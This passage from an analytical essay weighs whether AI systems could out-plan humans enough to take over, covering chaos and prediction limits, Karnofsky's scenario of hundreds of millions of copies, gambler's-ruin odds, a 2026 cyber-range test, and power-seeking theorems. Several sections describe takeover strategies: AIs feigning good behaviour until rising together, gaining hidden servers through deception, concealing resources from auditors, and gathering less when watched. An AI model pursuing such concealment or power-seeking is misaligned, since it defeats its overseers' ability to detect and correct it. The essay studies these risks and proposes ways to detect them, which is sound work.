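If the ball is off its intended path by a small distance d when it reaches a disk of radius R, it strikes the disk at a point where the surface faces a direction that differs by at least d/R. A ball bounces off a surface at the angle at which it arrives, so its new direction is wrong by twice that, at least 2d/R. If the next disk is a distance L away, the ball arrives there at least 2Ld/R off course. With disks of radius 2 centimetres placed 5 centimetres apart, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce and is at least 5ᴺ times its original size after N bounces.

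If the error in the ball's starting position is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows some 244 million times over 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball aimed at the middle of one could miss it. Better engineering can't overcome this limit because, under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, which in turn causes an error in its later position.

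Better instruments extend the forecast surprisingly little. Because an error grows fivefold with each bounce, measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by ln 1000 / ln 5, or about 4.3 bounces. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 4.3. A rival who spends vastly more on sensors and computers can therefore predict only slightly further ahead.

The same calculation shows that there can be a lot of room for improvement even when prediction has an absolute limit. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces before the error reaches 2 centimetres. A player at the limit, with atomic precision, could predict about 12.

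It is harder to establish whether politics behaves like pinball. Heninger and Johnson admit that such claims about messy systems are difficult to prove. Their strongest example is the brain. Experiments have found chaotic behaviour in single neurons and small networks, though the same cells behave predictably in other conditions. AI Impacts reports that this kind of chaos typically develops in less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain might soon stop matching the original. If so, an AI that tested a threat on the copy could not count on the person responding the same way. People are still predictable in many ways, and running a shop depends on this. The overall pattern of a chaotic system's behaviour is often easier to predict than what it will do next, though in some systems the pattern itself shifts unpredictably.

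### Replies to the argument from chaos

The argument seems to apply equally to people. If chaos is common and prevents the prediction that planning needs, humans should not be able to plan far ahead either. Yet people have put astronauts on the moon and built companies that have lasted for generations, by finding the parts of the world that are regular enough to rely on. To show that a superintelligence could do no better, a sceptic would have to show that humans have already found nearly all of those parts. The pinball calculation gives no evidence of this, and the continuing growth of science and technology suggests that much remains to be found.

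Wealth and technology also differ from the weather. The atmosphere varies within a limited range of conditions, so after a while its current state is almost no help in predicting its state on a given date. Economies have kept growing for centuries, and resources gained now can still be useful decades later. A defender of the essay can reply that simple rules capture this steady part of the future, since it doesn't take a brilliant mind to know that more money helps. That is a fair reply about foresight, but it leaves open whether an AI could act on the simple rule much more effectively than people do.

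In a conflict, too, a planner only has to do better than its opponents. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy can choose a better moment to attack, even if neither side can see a month ahead. The logarithmic returns in pinball make such a lead hard to obtain, but it still has some value. That value depends on how often the planner can use the lead and how much it can stake each time.

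The strongest reply is that a planner can often control what it can't predict. Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well, and catch it again when it comes back. They never allow 12 bounces, so they don't need to forecast them. If the player in the three-disk game could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it back on course after every bounce, the error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction but no further, and the game could continue indefinitely. Engineers use the same principle to balance a pendulum upside down, where the slightest disturbance would normally topple it.

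Heninger is wrong to conclude that someone who can't predict a system can't plan to do consistently well in it. His conclusion holds only when the planner can neither steer the system nor stay out of it.

Steering a government is harder than steering a ball, however. The player needs to see what is happening and be able to correct it, and an AI trying to stay hidden has few chances to do either without attracting attention. Its opponents can also deliberately make themselves less predictable. Heninger guesses that some pinball machines release extra balls because their designers want to bring back the chaos that good players have removed. People guarding against an AI could similarly inspect it at random times or change who has to approve its actions.

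The argument from unpredictability succeeds against one kind of takeover story. AI Impacts describes an example in which a confined AI says something that slightly alters a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons to kill everyone. Each step would require an exact prediction about particular people, and no intelligence could make all of them. We should give very little weight to scenarios that depend on such a plan, or on any detailed plan that has to run for years without revision.

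Barak and Edelman's evidence does not establish their broader conclusion that AI would have no great advantage over people in strategy. AI Impacts accepts that chaos makes the gap between AI and people smaller than one might expect but sees no proof that it is close to zero, which seems right. An AI might still be much better than people at forecasting over weeks, noticing that a plan is failing, and choosing plans that depend on few predictions. Chaos therefore does not rule out superhuman strategy, though this does not prove that such strategy is possible.

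Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Barak and Edelman call for research on how noise affects reinforcement-learning systems of different complexity. If large models lost their lead over small ones as a task became less predictable, that would support the idea that greater intelligence stops helping over long time horizons. The case for a low limit on strategic ability would be much weaker if large models kept their lead by learning to work around the noise.

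## The view that adequate strategy plus other advantages would be enough

Perhaps no human or machine can plan much better than the best human groups. AI systems might still take over if they had enough other advantages, such as numbers, close coordination, technical skill or better weapons. Speed might also help, as might gathering resources without a detailed plan for using them. On this view, an AI would only need to plan about as well as a competent person.

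### Hundreds of millions of copies

In an essay on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that AI systems with human-like skill at research and planning are working together to defeat humanity, whatever their reasons. By defeat, he means that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He grants that something like Bostrom's superpowers could bring this about, but he thinks the danger would remain even if AI never became much cleverer than people, because the systems could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

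Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies relies on the fact that training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run on less computing power, so he thinks their number could reach billions.

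This rough estimate adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, with a running cost one tenth of the report's central estimate. Changing only the running cost to the report's central figure would cut the number to about 30 million, though Karnofsky says that using all of the report's central assumptions would raise it. Even 30 million skilled workers would be far more than any company or army employs.

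"Human-level" also describes only the individual copies. Karnofsky suggests that each might match unusually well-paid people such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders. Those wages are high partly because the skills are scarce, so hundreds of millions of copies couldn't all earn them, but together they might do far more research than humanity does now. His argument therefore doesn't require superhuman strategy, but it still assumes that the AIs can supply a superhuman amount of labour.

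The argument depends most on the premise that the systems coordinate. Critics object that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one actor can bring down civilisation. Karnofsky answers that the important comparison is between the total strength of AIs and that of humans. His answer works only if most AIs end up on the same side, which he assumes for the sake of argument. If many of them stayed loyal to their users, the count of 300 million would be a poor guide to who would win.

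### How much planning the systems would need

The plan in Karnofsky's main scenario is simple. The AIs mostly behave well while people build more of them and put them to work throughout the economy, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks until they can rise together. The AIs' main problem is that people could shut down the servers, so they need computers that people can't easily reach or don't know are running hostile AIs. He expects them to get these through human allies or deception. Many human rebels with equally simple plans have failed because they misjudged the moment or somebody informed on them.

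Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spells out how much planning ability would make a system worth worrying about. His argument concerns systems with these properties:

- advanced capability, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or political strategy
- agentic planning, meaning that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world
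- strategic awareness, meaning that this model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people

A strategically aware system could work out "about as well as humans can" what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A mediocre planner would qualify if it understood what money and servers are for, but AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, does not, because it models only the Go board. Strategy is one of the tasks that can count towards advanced capability, but a system could also count as advanced through hacking or science while planning no better than a person.

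This makes strategic awareness a low bar. Carlsmith deliberately set his conditions low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening even in large numbers. Strategic awareness explains why a system might seek power, but whether it succeeds depends on its other abilities and on the opposition. Carlsmith doesn't treat success as certain. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

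### Trading skill against resources

The gambler's ruin, a problem in probability theory, shows how far resources can make up for a lack of skill. *Notes on the Gamber’s Ruin Problem* (2018) describes a version in which two players each start with some money, and the loser of each round pays the winner one unit until one player has nothing left.

Let p be one side's chance of winning a round, q = 1 − p its chance of losing it, and P(i) its chance of winning the whole contest when it holds i of the N units. After the next round it will hold either one unit more or one unit less, so

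P(i) = p × P(i + 1) + q × P(i − 1).

It follows that each extra unit adds q/p times as much to the chance of victory as the unit before it did. A side with no units has lost and a side with all N has won, so P(0) = 0 and P(N) = 1. Adding up the steps between them gives the solution in lecture notes by Sigman (2009):

P(i) = (1 − (q/p)ⁱ) / (1 − (q/p)ᴺ), or simply i/N if p and q are equal.

The table applies this to two sides that hold 100 units between them.

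| Starting units | Chance of winning each round | Chance of winning the contest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 98% |
| 10 | 52% | 55% |
| 1 | 52% | 8% |
| 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 56% | 91% |

A tiny edge in skill almost decides a contest between sides with equal resources. The same edge helps a side with 10 units almost as much, raising its chance of winning from 10 to 55 per cent, but that side still loses nearly half the time because a short run of bad luck can wipe out its resources. A side with 90 units, the position Karnofsky has in mind for a huge population of AIs, wins nine times out of ten with no edge. A side with only 10 units can do equally well without being brilliant, but it has to be consistently better than its opponent, winning about 56 per cent of rounds.

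These results assume that little is at stake in each round. With 50 units and a 52 per cent chance per round, the contest lasts about 1,200 rounds on average, long enough for luck to even out. If each round moved ten units instead of one, the same side would win only 60 per cent of the time. If a single round settled everything, it would win 52 per cent of the time.

An all-or-nothing round also cancels the benefit of resources, since a side with 90 units would do no better than a side with 10. Such a gamble therefore makes sense for a weak side with no edge, but not for a strong one. An open bid for power looks much more like one big round than 1,200 small ones, because a failed attempt alerts everyone. An AI only slightly better than its opponents would then face nearly even odds. It would do better to take small steps that it could survive losing, such as competing for customers.

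The formula also assumes that rounds are independent, which they rarely are in politics. A planner that misunderstands how a government reacts will keep making the same mistake, and opponents who discover one attempt will prepare for the next. Copies of a single model probably share blind spots, so 300 million copies would not give 300 million independent opinions about a plan.

In another respect, the model understates the weaker side's chances. In the model, the weaker side can gain resources only by taking them from its opponent, but an AI could grow rich through trade that also made people richer, and so enter a conflict with much more than it had at first.

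### What the December 2026 cyber test showed

Technical skill is the advantage with the clearest recent evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures it by having AI models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on an earlier, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, without human help.

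That network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, writes that the institute took five months to design, build and secure it, and did not plant any weaknesses for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive said he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold for much longer.

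The models received a goal and had to work out how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. That is planning and adapting of a sort, but no person or AI responded to the attack, although automated protection software was running. The network was also small, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

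The result is therefore strong evidence of technical skill but almost no evidence that the models can predict an adversary's countermoves. OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can, for example, devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets given only a general goal. Constantin reports that the institute thinks the test supports this rating for both models. But these "strategies" are ways to break into a computer system, and a model could be excellent at finding them yet unable to predict what a government would do after discovering the break-in.

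GPT-6 Astra's technical skill is also limited. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in a separate set of tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category, "Elite".

Each run of the simulation cost $168, so little was lost when an attempt failed, and a small advantage helps most when failure matters little. Outside a simulation, failure would matter little only while nobody noticed the attempts. A company that caught one could fix the weakness and warn others, which would make every later attempt harder.

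### Whether the advantages combine without a great strategist

Critics of this view can object that someone still has to decide how to use these advantages, including which networks are worth entering, what the hundreds of millions of workers should do, and when to stop. If that decision-maker is only average, the labour and skill may go to waste. Carlsmith himself warns that beating the best individual workers, even by a wide margin, doesn't mean beating the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, including AI systems that work as intended.

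One reply is that ordinary leaders routinely combine the work of specialists successfully. The Swedish data on chief executives suggest that people can run very large firms without exceptional scores on cognitive tests. Carlsmith adds that copies of one system might share information and coordinate much better than groups of people. But executives rely on contracts, courts and police, which a group of AIs working in secret would have to do without. Competent planning might be enough for a side with an overwhelming advantage in other respects. The smaller that advantage, the more a takeover would depend on how good the planning was.

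### Numbers and secrecy

Large numbers of copies also make a plot harder to hide. If each copy that knows of the plan independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 copies and 63 per cent with a million. With 300 million, exposure is practically certain. But copies of the same model might not behave independently. They might all stay quiet, or the same question might lead many of them to reveal the plan.

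Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He points out that civil wars and revolutions can break out quickly once people see a chance to succeed together. If AIs behaved the same way, most wouldn't need to know of any plot beforehand, so there would be little to expose. He also imagines scattered incidents in which AI systems cause trouble but the world goes on using them.

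Carlsmith suggests that warnings might become rarer as systems improve, because a system that understands why power is useful will probably also understand what happens if people catch it seeking power. Developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. Even a clear warning does not guarantee a solution. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were reaching a consensus on climate change by the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

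These replies answer much of the objection about secrecy, but they make timing more important. AIs that waited for an opportunity and then rose together would have close to a single chance, so they could not learn from a failed attempt. They would also have to recognise the right moment, perhaps without discussing it. Superhuman judgement would be a real help with this, even if the rest of the plan required nothing special.

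### The size of the opposition

Governments and companies start with nearly all the money, factories, land and weapons. An AI that had just escaped its developer's control would be closer to the side with one unit than the side with ten. It might try to catch up by inventing better technology, but Carlsmith notes that research and manufacturing can require laboratories, workers and infrastructure that people would notice. Governments might also restrict or ban certain systems after a serious incident. He gives the example of nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-known accidents.

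Karnofsky replies that people will hand over the resources themselves because they benefit from doing so. He expects companies to use AI systems in high-level decisions and to let them operate cars and robots, and he thinks armies may let them operate drones. Carlsmith argues that if an AI could help its users win an election, cure a disease or gain a military lead, people who refused to use it would fall behind those who accepted. AIs and humans might therefore be much closer to equal by the time any conflict began.

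This is the most important reply for the view that ordinary strategy is enough, because otherwise the AI side would start with too little for a modest edge to make victory likely. But an AI that manages a factory or a bank account doesn't own it. Its employer can withdraw the authority at any time, as if an opponent in the gambler's ruin could take units back between rounds. How much AI systems could gain through delegation depends on whether people keep the ability to take back what they have delegated, and whether they would accept what they would lose by doing so.

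## Gathering resources and keeping options open instead of planning in detail

An AI that people trust with money, computers and authority doesn't have to know in advance how it will use them. It could gather whatever is likely to be useful, avoid losses it couldn't recover from, and decide what to do once the situation is clearer. This option-preserving accumulation might let an agent act strategically in a world too unpredictable for long plans. Barak and Edelman's argument counts mainly against detailed plans that run for years, so it would matter much less for takeover if accumulation worked against opponents.

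### Goals that serve other goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different aims would have the same basic "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody counteracts them. One of his examples, from Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose goal is to play chess. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

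*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals because these improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals and situations. An agent that survives can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own life. It has a similar reason to keep its final goals from changing. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also lists better thinking, better technology and basic resources such as space, matter and energy. An agent could turn these resources into hardware, backups or protection, whatever its final goal.

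Bostrom offered the thesis to help people predict an agent whose goals they don't know. An agent could also use it as a rule of thumb, gathering what most plans would need when it can't tell which plan will work. That takes much less foresight than working out every step. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* examines an argument with a similar route to takeover, in which superhuman AI slowly comes to control the future by gathering power and resources. But the AI in that argument gets more of them than people do because it is far more intelligent, so the argument isn't evidence that an ordinary strategist could do the same.

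### Muddling through and the value of waiting

Governments and investors have long acted without full plans. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't follow the textbook method of setting out their goals, listing every means and predicting all the consequences. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current one, choose one, see what happens and adjust. Because each step is small, mistakes usually do little damage and the next step can correct them. Lindblom thought this better than "a futile attempt at superhuman comprehensiveness".

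But his officials worked in the open. They judged a policy partly by whether the interested parties could agree on it, and other agencies and pressure groups caught much of what any one official overlooked. An AI that hid its aims would lose most of that help.

Economists explain more exactly why it can be better to decide later. Suppose a factory costs 100 million to build and is equally likely to be worth 150 million or 70 million, depending on demand that becomes clear next year. Building now earns 10 million on average (110 − 100). Waiting and building only if demand is high earns 50 million half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 25 million if we ignore interest. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), treat the chance to wait as an option that the investor gives up by building, and count its value as part of the cost of building.

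Greater uncertainty makes this option more valuable. If the factory might be worth 190 million or 30 million, building now still earns 10 million on average, but waiting earns an average of 45 million. Uncertainty therefore makes flexibility more valuable even as it ruins detailed plans, which is the best reason to think accumulating resources could make up for limited foresight. But flexibility gives an AI no special advantage, because governments and companies can also save, wait and adapt.

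Waiting is also worthwhile only if the opportunity still exists afterwards. In the original example, a 60 per cent chance that a competitor takes the market during the year cuts the value of waiting from 25 million to 10 million, which is the value of building at once.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether the structure of an agent's situation gives it a tendency to gather power, or whether people only expect this because they imagine machines to be like themselves. They used a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and each state gives it some reward. A goal is an assignment of rewards to states. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

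Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the total reward that an agent starting in state s would collect if it always chose perfectly. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, so it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

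Suppose an agent must choose once between two corridors. The left one leads to outcome A, where the agent stays for good. The right one leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to B, C or D and stay there. Only the final outcome matters, and the values of the four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. The agent knows these values, but we don't. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the right corridor is the better choice three times in four.

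Counting gives the same answer. If the values are 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. A gets the 10 in six of these, and another outcome gets it in the remaining 18. Swapping the values of A and B also turns any assignment that favours the left corridor into one that favours the right.

The general proof relies on this kind of symmetry. Suppose the states that can follow one choice include a relabelled copy of the states that can follow another. Swapping the rewards then turns any goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. So, under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many of the versions of any goal produced by such swaps favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

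In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a stronger result for a small environment with four places where an agent can stay, one of them a dead end. Avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least three-quarters of the versions of any goal, as in the corridor example. The share could be much higher in a large environment. They suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million would make dying immediately the best choice in the video game Pac-Man.

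Calculating POWER also requires a distribution for the values, which we can assume are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that stays at A with value r collects r/(1 − γ) in total. Subtracting the initial r and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives back r, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of A is 1/2. At the junction the agent takes the best of three values, which averages 3/4, so the junction's POWER is 3/4. These figures depend on the even spread, but the three-in-four chance that the right corridor is better would hold for any distribution without ties.

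The gain from extra options shrinks quickly here. With n outcomes open, POWER is n/(n + 1), so it is 0.9 with nine outcomes and 0.99 with 99. If an agent with nine outcomes open accepted a 10 per cent risk of ending up with nothing in order to get the other 90, its average would fall from 0.9 to about 0.89 (0.9 × 0.99). If a few outcomes were worth vastly more than the rest, new options could stay valuable for much longer. How far an agent would go to gather power therefore depends on what it wants, even if nearly every agent wants some power.

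### Why the theorem predicts less than it seems to

An optimal policy is already a perfect plan. The agent in the model knows its goal and how its actions affect the world, and only the people trying to predict it are uncertain. The theorem therefore supports the claim that options are useful for many goals well, but it doesn't show that gathering options can replace planning. POWER comes closer to describing an agent that decides later, since it measures how well the agent could expect to do if it learned its goal only after reaching a given state. But the calculation still assumes that the agent makes no mistakes from then on.

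The theorem also concerns what would be best for an agent across many possible goals, while a trained system's behaviour depends on the goals it actually acquired and how well it pursues them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex settings and that designers try to choose good goals. The sequel extends the argument to many non-optimal decision-makers, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes, but it doesn't establish how often real training produces each kind of goal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

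Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting goals in this way. He imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there is the best choice for most goals. Either designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or sophisticated agents would see that its states are all much the same, in which case we learn little by counting them. The corridor example has the same weakness. If we described outcome A as nine slightly different outcomes and drew a separate value for each, the left corridor would be best nine times out of 12, though nothing important about it had changed.

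Thorstad also points out that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it by any means necessary. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for takeover has to show that AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity to get it, and he thinks neither the theorem nor the informal arguments show this. His objection is about motives, so it doesn't count against gathering resources as a method for an AI that already wants to take over.

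In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are random and finds that the agent would be biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some bias towards keeping options open but doubts that this favours disempowering people, since an agent that disempowered them would have fewer others to interact with.

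Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats a position as more powerful if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A position that offers everything another does, and more, is at least as good for any goal. But most real choices are between positions that each offer possibilities the other lacks, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every such pair and still predict which position an agent with unknown goals would be more likely to choose.

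His proof uses two positions, which we can illustrate with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table gives the chance of a good result for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
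|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three of the four outcomes are good) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one of the four outcomes is good) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent should choose the power to prevent outcomes, and the other agent should choose the power to promote them. "Gather power and decide later" is therefore incomplete advice, because an agent sometimes needs a rough idea of its goal to know which kind of power to gather.

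Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. The thesis may predict little in a world with many strong actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An AI that starts out weak is in that world, and would have to get through it before having a good chance of near-absolute power.

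### When others respond to accumulation

Turner's model contains only one agent, so no one reacts when it gathers resources. In politics, others may unite against an actor they see accumulating resources, which international relations scholars call balancing.

Germany's naval build-up before the First World War is a well-known case. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office from 1897, got parliament to pass laws in 1898 and 1900 for a large battle fleet. The fleet was meant to be strong enough that Britain, even if it beat the German fleet, would be left too weak to face other naval powers, and so would prefer to make concessions in whatever disputes came up. Tirpitz knew that Germany would first have to pass through a "danger zone", when the fleet was large enough to alarm Britain but too small to deter it. Bernhard von Bülow, who became chancellor in 1900, compared the country to a caterpillar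 that had to be careful until it became a butterfly.

The strategy relied on Britain's quarrels with France and Russia being too deep to settle. Britain formed an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. It also brought battleships back to home waters and in 1906 launched HMS Dreadnought, which made older battleships obsolete. Germany built dreadnoughts too but never caught up, and from 1912 it gave priority to its army. Historians disagree about how much the German fleet led Britain to make its agreements with Japan, France and Russia, since Britain also had colonial reasons to seek them. But the fleet didn't win the concessions Tirpitz had hoped for, and Germany faced a stronger group of opponents than when he began.

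Gathering resources doesn't always have this effect. The United States overtook Britain economically around the same time, and Britain mostly chose to accommodate it, partly because the United States was far away and partly because its growth came largely from industry and trade, which also benefited Britain. An AI that grew rich by doing useful work might look more like the United States, while one that gathered weapons or control of power grids would look more like Germany. Predicting which kinds of growth will provoke resistance requires a good understanding of what alarms people.

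It is also easier to take resources away from an AI than from a country, because people can take back what they have delegated to the AI, while Britain could have removed the German fleet only by going to war. Even before anyone has evidence that an AI has bad intentions, regulators could limit how much computing power or money it may control. An AI could reduce this risk by spreading its holdings among many owners and countries, but it would then have more people to deceive and more transactions to explain.

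Even secure resources don't give an AI control. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could choose all the toppings, but only while the others go along. An AI whose users accept nearly all its suggestions has a similar kind of power. To take over, it would have to make people obey once they objected, or make their cooperation unnecessary. At that point it would have to give up some of its options and risk much of what it had gathered. Resources also help less in a single all-or-nothing contest, as the gambler's ruin calculation showed.

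Waiting may hurt an AI's chances. An AI that starts with a tenth of its rivals' resources would need about 26 years to catch up if its resources grew by 20 per cent a year and theirs by 10 per cent. If the rivals adopted AI tools of their own and grew by 18 per cent, it would need about 137 years. Developers also tend to replace their models long before then, and a successor might not share the AI's goals. Waiting therefore makes sense for an AI only if its resources grow much faster than everyone else's and it expects to remain in use.

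### What an accumulating AI would still have to judge

An AI that gathers resources doesn't need to predict a long chain of events, but it still needs some strategic skills, including concealment. Tirpitz couldn't hide battleships that parliament had to pay for, and an AI might not be able to hide its money or computing power from auditors. If it had an innocent explanation for these resources, it would need to conceal only their purpose. It would also need to judge when they had begun to cause alarm and when it was strong enough to act.

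Keeping options open also makes an agent an unreliable ally. Bostrom suggests that an agent could win trust by making it a final goal to honour its past commitments and letting others verify this. Allies would value such a commitment because the agent could no longer back out. The agent would therefore have to decide whose help was worth a permanent loss of freedom. A general rule couldn't settle this, because the answer depends on the particular people and institutions.

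Researchers could measure how much these judgements matter by having several AI agents compete for resources in a simulation where they can join forces against whoever is ahead. One agent would only follow a simple rule, to gather resources and avoid large losses. Another, with the same starting position, would also model its rivals and plan. If both won about equally often, gathering resources would be a good substitute for most of strategy. If the simple agent did well only when its rivals couldn't see its holdings, that would suggest it lacked skill at concealment. If it gathered plenty of resources in most games but seldom won, that would suggest the difficulty lay in timing or in turning resources into control.

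Companies could also look for evidence in ordinary use by checking whether their AI agents ask for more money, access or computing power than their tasks require. An agent that did so might just be careless or cautious. It would be much more worrying if the agent asked for less whenever it had reason to think somebody was checking, because it would then be adjusting how much it gathered in response to the people who could stop it.

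## What machine victories in Go, poker, StarCraft, Stratego and Diplomacy show

Machines have been beating the best human players at strategy games since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion. These victories are the clearest evidence that superhuman strategy of any kind exists. How relevant they are to a struggle against governments depends on how each system won and what its builders gave it.

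### Search and self-play in Go and chess

Deep Blue examined huge numbers of moves and judged the resulting positions by rules of thumb that experts had written. That approach failed in Go because nobody could write good enough rules. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that programs had to learn to judge Go positions from databases of human games or from self-play. DeepMind's AlphaGo began with human games and then improved by playing against itself. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016, and a later version beat Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Fortune (2016) reported that after Lee's single win, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis said the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses.

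DeepMind's next programs learned without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero only the rules and a neural network with random settings. For each position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses these to explore promising lines of play, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After each game AlphaZero plays against itself, training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

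AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero won by judging positions better. Barak and Edelman's picture of machine strategy as an enormous tree of replies fits AlphaZero less well than older programs, although AlphaZero still examined nearly 5 million positions a minute.

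The same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy that had mastered chess could not play Go.

### Poker and the safety of an equilibrium

Chess players can see the whole board, but poker is a game of imperfect information because each player's cards are hidden. A player who bets only on strong hands reveals them by betting, so a good player has to bluff. Rock-paper-scissors shows how a machine can learn to be unpredictable in the right way without knowing anything about its opponent.

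Say a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who picks each move at random a third of the time scores, on average,

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = 0,

whatever the opponent does. This is an equilibrium strategy, because if both sides use it, neither can gain by changing alone. In any two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum result. If u(x, y) is the first player's average score from playing strategy x against strategy y, the game has a value v and the first player has a strategy x\* such that

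u(x\*, y) ≥ v for every y.

In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy in advance, so the machine needs no model of the opponent. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) adds that a two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but a player's strategy from any one of them works equally well against the opponent's strategy from any other. A program can therefore calculate an equilibrium strategy before the game starts, without knowing who the opponent will be.

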